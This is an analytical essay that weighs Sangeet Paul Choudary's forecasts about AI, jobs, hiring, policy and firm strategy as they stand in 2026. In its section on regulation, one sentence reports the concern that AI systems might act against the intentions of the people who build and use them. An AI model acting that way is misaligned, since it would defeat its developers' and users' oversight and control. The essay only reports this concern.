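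Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, see a smaller skill premium as potentially good news, because more people can then do a job that used to be closed to them. In Choudary's taxi story, Google Maps let new drivers earn money in London, but he tells the story from the side of the established drivers.

O'Shaughnessy told Choudary that he was seeing junior jobs disappear in fields such as investment banking. Choudary did not dispute this, and neither gave figures. The findings might suggest that entry-level hiring would rise instead, since AI makes beginners more useful. But the findings and O'Shaughnessy's observation could both be true, because an AI system good enough to bring a beginner up to standard may also be good enough to do the beginner's work alone.

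Choudary explains why the damage might not show. In *The many fallacies of 'AI won't take your job, but someone using AI will'* he writes that most economic indicators measure whether jobs continue, not whether they have become commodities. This is true of employment figures, but wage records show what experienced and inexperienced people earn. If AI is reducing the skill premium, the gap between their wages should shrink.

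### Curiosity, curation and judgment

Choudary expects curiosity, curation and judgment, the skills he described to educators, to gain value as AI makes knowledge cheap. He explains why most fully in his post *Humans as 'luxury goods' in the age of AI*. He starts by distinguishing what matters to people from what they will pay for. Air is vital, for example, but it is usually free, and divers pay for it only because they need it in a tank. He therefore argues that people will pay for a human touch only if it is scarce and they want it, and he rejects the comforting idea that they will always pay for it.

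He uses "curiosity" to mean choosing a question that narrows the search. Many people trying to build aeroplanes worked on more powerful engines, while the Wright brothers asked how to control the machine in the air. That question let them test ideas cheaply with gliders and wind tunnels. He argues that AI makes the choice of question more important because it will supply endless plausible answers to a bad one.

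Choudary thinks recommendation software only matches things to people's existing tastes, whereas a good human curator changes those tastes. He also thinks judgment includes bearing the risk of a decision. On CXOTalk, he said, as an example, that machines perform all of an anaesthetist's tasks in the operating room and that anaesthetists earn their high pay by managing the risk to the patient.

The consultant experiment gives some support to the point about judgment. In a second task, Dell'Acqua and colleagues hid the key to a business problem in interview notes, where GPT-4 was likely to miss it. Consultants without AI got the right answer about 84% of the time, compared with 71% for those with AI alone and 60% for those who also received a short introduction to writing prompts. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that learning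 to use the tool is enough. Graders who did not know the right answer found the recommendations written with AI more persuasive, even when those recommendations were wrong.

So poor judgment hurt results, at least with GPT-4, but that does not mean judgment will stay scarce. In *Slow-burn AI*, Choudary himself dismisses the argument that doctors will be safe because judgment becomes more valuable once AI can diagnose. He writes that a platform that records everything between doctor and patient can eventually absorb the judgment as well. He does not explain why this would happen to doctors and not to the knowledge workers he advises to rely on judgment.

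### A hiring test

O'Shaughnessy raised the question of how an employer would recognise these abilities. He asked Choudary to design a short, falsifiable exercise that would reveal all three and be very hard to game. Choudary warned that he was answering off the cuff.

Choudary would let candidates use any AI tool and give them open-ended questions, including some that might not make sense. The interviewer would watch what they asked the AI, which answers they kept and why, and how each answer shaped their next question. At two or three points, candidates would have to commit fully to one option and defend it.

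When O'Shaughnessy asked how people would cheat, Choudary first raised more basic problems. The interviewers grew up in the old system and may not know how to recognise good curiosity or judgment. Nobody could standardise or audit the test, so it would leave room for favouritism, and large companies would struggle to run it. Candidates would also learn what to say, as they did with the unusual questions Google and the consulting firms used to ask. He suggested testing people in groups so that arbitrary choices would cancel out. That might even out the candidates' luck, but it wouldn't correct for a biased interviewer.

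The test has another weakness. By his own definition, judgment means bearing the consequences of a decision, and a candidate in an interview risks only the job offer. Asking for complete conviction may reward people who are good at sounding certain, including the theatrical candidates O'Shaughnessy specifically wanted to screen out. His own method comes closer to what they were looking for. His company gives promising people a consulting contract of three to six months and sees how they work. This is slow and expensive, and he doubted that a large corporation could do it.

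This matters for Choudary's forecast about pay as well as for recruiters. Employers will pay extra for judgment only if they can tell who has it. Choudary had already conceded on Getting Smart that this is hard, partly because a decision that works in one situation can be disastrous in another. If employers cannot assess judgment, they may judge candidates by their degrees and famous former employers instead, and the extra pay would go to people who already have those.

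### Sensors and executors

A CXOTalk viewer, Aliza Sweiry, asked for examples of future jobs that are hard to imagine today. Choudary described a pattern instead. He said AI will do most of the execution but "cannot sense new opportunities" or pick up weak signals of change. Some people will therefore specialise in sensing and be very well paid, while others will work with AI to carry out the ideas and may not be paid so well.

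Shortly afterwards in the CXOTalk transcript, he warned viewers against planning to do whatever AI cannot do today. He called this a fallacy because it assumes that AI will not improve and that the system around the job will not change. His forecast about sensors relies on this reasoning.

Earlier in the same conversation, Choudary had also described software that senses opportunities when he praised Shein's trend-spotting system. He said traditional fashion companies sent experts to Milan and Tokyo to spot trends. Those experts were sensors as he uses the word, and at Shein an algorithm does much of their work.

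The claim looked doubtful for clothing when he made it, and by late 2026 it is hard to defend as a general statement. AI agents now carry out long projects largely by themselves, and AI has produced original results in mathematics and science. People usually chose the problems, so this does not prove that AI can pick a promising market for a new company. But AI is good at noticing faint patterns in large amounts of information.

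Choudary could fix the forecast by dropping the word "cannot". If every company can buy software that spots the same opportunities, they will all pursue them and none will gain much. A person who knows something that is not in the data, or who can act when others can't, would still be worth a high salary. That argument holds even if AI improves, and it fits his advice to look for whatever has become scarce. But it also makes the well-paid group much smaller, because most people who now spot trends for a living use information that an AI system can read too.

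## Proposals, forecasts and what changed by 2026

Choudary expects AI to leave a small group of people very well paid and a much larger group with little bargaining power. He proposes ways for governments to help the larger group but cites no trials or studies to support his proposals. He made most of these proposals in September 2025, when Jim O'Shaughnessy raised the problem of people who fail in the new economy through no fault of their own.

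### Reskilling and basic income

Choudary called reskilling a "cop-out answer" and gave three reasons. The first was that machines learn faster than people can retrain. The second was that people don't know what to retrain for, because that depends on what the new economy will value. The third, that society must share out value in some other way, is a conclusion rather than a reason. On CXOTalk two months later, he said that in earlier waves of technology the new jobs were not necessarily open to the people who had lost the old ones, which would work better as a third reason.

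The first objection is weaker than it sounds, since people don't have to outlearn a machine to earn a living, only to do something worth paying for. The second is stronger, but it also applies to Choudary's own advice to work out what the future system will value and retrain for that. When Michael Krigsman told him that most people have no idea how to think about a future system, Choudary replied with the example of magicians, who put old tricks into new stories and spectacles once people could expose any new trick on the internet. But magicians still had audiences, unlike the content writers Choudary says he knows, who lost their jobs and can't find anything that pays as well.

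Choudary also rejects a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. He says it taxes a little out of a broken system and redistributes it, but gives the recipients no way back into that system. O'Shaughnessy thought the evidence against basic income was "fairly overwhelming" but wanted to keep it as an option. Neither named a trial. Choudary's objection assumes that there will be work to go back to. If there isn't, people will need an income most of all, and if there is, some of them could live on the payment while they look for work.

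### A higher bar for automation

Choudary's alternative is to slow some automation down. If AI can do a task with 70% accuracy, policymakers could require 90% before allowing it to be automated, so that people keep doing the task while they move into other work. Society would accept lower efficiency now instead of paying taxes for a basic income later. He admitted that many listeners would dislike the idea and that such policies are hard to design.

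How much time this gains depends on how fast AI improves. If accuracy rises by ten points a year, AI takes two years to get from 70% to 90%. At 20 points a year it takes one year, and at 40 points, six months. If the error rate instead halves every year, going from 30 mistakes in every 100 attempts to 10 takes about 19 months. If it halves every six months, that takes less than ten months. AI has improved so much since September 2025 that a bar introduced then would probably have stopped protecting many office tasks already.

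The policy would also protect an odd selection of jobs. No sensible firm would let software run its payroll if it got 30% of payments wrong, so the policy would change nothing there. It would matter most where mistakes do little harm, as in first drafts of marketing copy, but it is hard to say what 90% accuracy means for that kind of work.

A bigger problem is that the proposal relies on the task-centred view that Choudary rejects everywhere else. In his own story about typists, the job disappeared although nobody automated typing, so a rule about when firms may automate a task would not have saved it.

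### Taxes, care work and regulators

A CXOTalk viewer named Jyoti asked what should change as the gap between rich and poor widens. Choudary said AI markets would be "winner-take-most". A company with more data builds a better product, which attracts more users and produces more data, until the next wave of technology changes which companies lead. He expects a lot of income to move from people who earn wages to people who own businesses and machines, and he expects governments to need completely new ways to tax and redistribute it.

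Existing taxes can raise less money when AI replaces workers. For example, if a government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%, and a firm replaces $1 million of wages with AI and keeps the whole saving as profit, tax revenue falls from $300,000 to $200,000 while more people need help. Choudary did not say what the new taxes should fall on or how governments should spend the money. His objection to basic income would also apply to simply paying the money out to people.

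He was more specific about care work. O'Shaughnessy, who had seen people crying alone in a rehabilitation facility, suggested AI companions for the elderly, but Choudary thought the choice between human and AI companions was too narrow. Many care platforms pay for separate, measurable tasks and send whichever carer is available. He would pay carers more the longer they stay with the same person. For comparison, he said good ratings let an Airbnb host charge more, while a polite Uber driver gets five stars but no extra money.

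O'Shaughnessy pointed out a difficulty with the comparison. A friend had rented from an Airbnb host who knew his regular guests so well that he was leaving the platform to deal with them directly. A care platform that encouraged long relationships would run the same risk. Families or governments would also have to fund the extra pay.

Choudary proposed that regulators adopt "learning regulation". Institutions such as unions and tax systems change far more slowly than technology, so he wants many separate points where officials can see what is happening, instead of a single top-down system. He did not say who would make the final decision, partly because Krigsman had asked for a tweet-length answer. Several regulators watching different industries might notice problems sooner, but they would also have to coordinate to agree on what to do.

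### What changed between the two interviews

Jim O'Shaughnessy interviewed Choudary again in mid-2026. Their second conversation, *How AI Will Reshape the Knowledge Economy*, covers much of the same ground as the first, so comparing the two shows where Choudary's views changed.

In 2025, Choudary said that AI was ultimately "another technology". By mid-2026 he thought even electricity was too small a comparison, and he preferred agriculture, wood or minerals. He argued that AI changes the basic input to production, while most firms take their inputs as given and only improve how they use them. He compared us to people who have just discovered agriculture and not yet realised that they will make clothes from cotton.

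This is a change of emphasis, since he still thinks the reorganisation around AI matters more than the tasks it speeds up, and agriculture was a technology too. But the shipping container changed how goods moved rather than what people made them from, so his old parallel fits the new claim poorly. The new claim is also harder to test, because disappointing results in 2026 hardly count against it if AI is at the stage of the first farms.

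In 2025 Choudary presented coordination without consensus as a way for small companies to compete with large ones on nearly even terms. In 2026 he added that once enough customers make decisions through a newcomer's AI layer, the newcomer would want to "flip it" and impose its own interfaces on the older companies.

That is a refinement, since he had already said in 2025 that coordination always involves power. But it undermines what he told regulators that year, because a regulator who goes easy on a small newcomer may be helping to create the next gatekeeper. The system would then also depend on market power, which AI was supposed to make unnecessary.

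Choudary's tone changed most on young workers. When O'Shaughnessy asked in 2025 how they would find apprenticeships and mentors, Choudary said that the model of one degree leading to one career would break down. People would earn and learn in the same places, follow winding careers, and rent AI as skilled labour for $20 a month. He thought this would happen naturally. In 2026 he said he did not have "very good advice" for the young.

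He argued that firms will find an untrained beginner more trouble than a well-trained AI system, so the jobs in which people used to develop judgment will disappear. He thought people who started university in 2020 had it hardest, because they spent the pandemic at home and ChatGPT launched as they came out of it. He still recommended small experiments and constant learning, but admitted that he had not answered the question well.

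Choudary already thought in 2025 that the old career ladder was disappearing, so his forecast is the same in both interviews, but he reversed his earlier reassurance. This also makes his advice to rely on curiosity, curation and judgment less widely useful, since it works best for people who are already experienced.

The evidence that AI is closing off entry-level jobs is less clear than either man assumed. The World Economic Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (January 2026) uses LinkedIn data to argue that hiring has cooled for reasons other than AI. Hiring was 20–35% below its pre-pandemic level in advanced economies but 40% above it in India. However, these figures cover all workers, not just new ones, and are almost a year old.

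### The learning architecture, America and China

The fourth change concerns how firms gain an advantage. In 2026 Choudary said it will come from a "learning architecture", his term for a firm's way of measuring and improving its whole production process, not only what customers see. His main example is the electric car. Drivers care about range, which depends on the battery, the charger and the charging network. A company that keeps measuring how these three work together can improve them together, which a company that only makes a better battery can't do. He calls the connections between parts "couplings" and thinks firms gain the advantage by owning them.

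He expects this to reverse 50 years in which firms broke production into pieces and outsourced what they could. He said a firm will need to own the entire production system to guarantee the best result. In 2025 he had said that value was moving from companies that own assets to those that coordinate without owning them. He had also praised the shipping container for letting manufacturers split products into components.

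As Choudary worded it, the learning architecture reverses his 2025 argument. But one of his examples is Shein, which orders from partner factories. If a firm only needs to control what gets measured at each stage, the learning architecture refines the earlier argument. Executives would need to know which he means before investing, because buying factories costs far more than collecting data from them.

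Choudary uses the same idea to contrast American and Chinese AI companies. He thinks the Americans expect to eventually make their money from the AI model itself, while the Chinese want models to become cheap and interchangeable so that they can profit from what goes with them, such as energy, robots and factories. When O'Shaughnessy asked which approach would win, Choudary said they were playing different games. But later in the conversation he said he believed value would end up where the Chinese were betting.

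Choudary used Shein, a clothing company, as evidence for the contrast, and gave no figures for what any AI developer earns from its models. He also used Tesla, an American company, to explain the learning architecture, although he was arguing that the West had neglected physical production. The contrast may describe a real difference in emphasis between the two countries, but it doesn't describe every company in either.

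### Why American AI companies ask for regulation

O'Shaughnessy thought the big AI developers were making "desperate attempts for regulatory capture", meaning they wanted rules written to protect them from competitors. Choudary first talked about copyright, saying that new technologies often let companies fence off a public good and profit from it before the law catches up. He credited this idea to the book *Power and Progress*. He then said he believed American developers were also calling for regulation because they had realised the Chinese had a different strategy. If American companies need to make money from models, cheap Chinese models threaten them.

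The companies give other reasons. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that AI could do significant harm to the world, and proposed licences for the most powerful models. Anthropic has argued for rules because AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and because AI systems might act against the intentions of the people who build and use them. No one raises that last danger on CXOTalk or in either Infinite Loops conversation, even though Choudary's plans give AI a central role in how firms make decisions.

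Both explanations can be true. The specific rules a company wants are better evidence than its general support for regulation. Anthropic's support for limits on selling advanced chips to China fits Choudary's reading well. Altman's call for licences fits it less well, because he made it before Chinese models were serious competition. Licences could still protect OpenAI from smaller American rivals, which is closer to O'Shaughnessy's charge than to Choudary's reading.

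### The forecasts so far

Choudary rarely says when he expects his forecasts to come true. He told O'Shaughnessy in 2026 that a person should bet on the outcome instead of the timeline, since the change might come in two years or five. That is reasonable advice for planning a career, but a company that invests five years too early can run out of money. He was more careful about boards, saying they may decline a bet if they have worked through the scenarios first.

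The most specific forecast comes from Redefining AI, a podcast by the software company Squirro. According to Squirro's show notes (*The Great AI Reshuffle 2026 Predictions*), Choudary expects a "narrative correction" within 18 months, as organisations stop asking what AI is and start asking what it does to their structure and investments. *Spotlight Fourteen*, a trailer for the same episode, forecasts a market correction and "narrative reset" over the next three to four years. The timelines differ, but they could both be right if opinion changes before share prices do.

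| Forecast | Made | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative correction | Winter 2025–26 | Mid-2027 | Some signs |
| Market correction and narrative reset | Winter 2025–26 | About 2029 | Too early to judge |
| "Total reshuffle" (CXOTalk) | November 2025 | 2030–2035 | Too early to judge |

Some people now make Choudary's argument. In *Five AI mistakes companies can't afford to make* (Business Today, August 2026), Satish Viswanathan, a former managing director at the consultancy Accenture, complains that firms are rushing to deploy AI and overlooking the redesign needed to profit from it. This suggests that the discussion has moved towards Choudary's view but that many companies have not. In September, Ghosh (2026) reported an estimate by the research firm Gartner that by 2029 companies may need to rehire up to 30% of the workers they replaced with AI, often at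 a higher cost. This is another forecast, but if it proves right, it would count against treating AI as a simple replacement for staff.

The communications company Bird shows how hard it is to tell reorganisation from automation. It went from more than 1,000 employees to about 120 in roughly three years while automating its operations and changing how it hires, according to Business Today's *This firm cut its workforce from 1000 to 120 in three years* (2026). A supporter of Choudary could say that Bird redesigned itself, while someone with the task-centred view could say that it automated most of its tasks. The cuts also began well before Choudary made the forecast.

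The show notes describe the focus on AI's intelligence as a distraction, and this part of the forecast has held up badly so far. Interest in what AI can do has grown since then because AI can do much more. Companies have good reason to follow this progress, since it determines how they could reorganise.

Choudary told O'Shaughnessy in 2025 that clients pay consulting firms both for a solution and for bearing some of the risk that it fails. If AI companies supply standard solutions to everyone, he forecast, they will collect enough experience to estimate how often each solution fails. New kinds of insurers could then sell cover for that risk, much as he says insurers already use shared data on soil and weather in farming. He called this a proposal and gave no date for it. It depends on business problems being as similar to one another as fields are, which seems more likely for routine tax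 work than for mergers.

### The new edition

O'Shaughnessy asked Choudary in mid-2026 how his outlook had changed since the book came out. He replied that he had spent the year checking the book's concepts against events, which had helped him see where they apply and where they don't. An updated edition, due later in 2026, would explain this with "a lot more nuance". He did not name any concept that had failed.

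Other parts of the conversation suggest what he may have in mind. He said established firms can keep their value if something protects their position. For example, the law requires an auditor's signature however much of the audit AI does, but nothing similar protects a copywriter. He also said that Figma, his example of a company built around a new technology, now faces the problem it once posed for Adobe. AI companies such as Anthropic can work across an entire design system in ways that Figma, which was designed before generative AI, finds hard to match. Both points usefully limit his thesis by making it less of a rule that newcomers win.

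His method of checking the book is weaker. He has turned about 15 years of notes, more than 100,000 ideas by his count, into a knowledge graph (a database of concepts and the links between them). He compares the book with what the graph would predict, but the graph comes from his own reading and thinking, so agreement shows only that he is consistent. He also runs case studies of other industries through it, which would be a better test if he published the ones that didn't fit.

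The edition does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026, so its changes are still unknown. Choudary has released a companion website, which he announced on 31 May 2026 in *How to reimagine your work in the age of AI*, a post in his newsletter, *Platforms, AI, and the Economics of BigTech*. The site has a map of the book's concepts and separate routes through its arguments about jobs, organisations, ecosystems and the economy. He had promised a companion for early 2026 and at first planned it as another book.

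In the same post, Choudary promised a jobs index for the following week. He said it would apply the book's thesis to market data to estimate how far AI is "reshuffling" particular jobs. Such an index can rank jobs by how exposed they are if the thesis is right, but testing the thesis would require comparing those rankings with later changes in people's pay.
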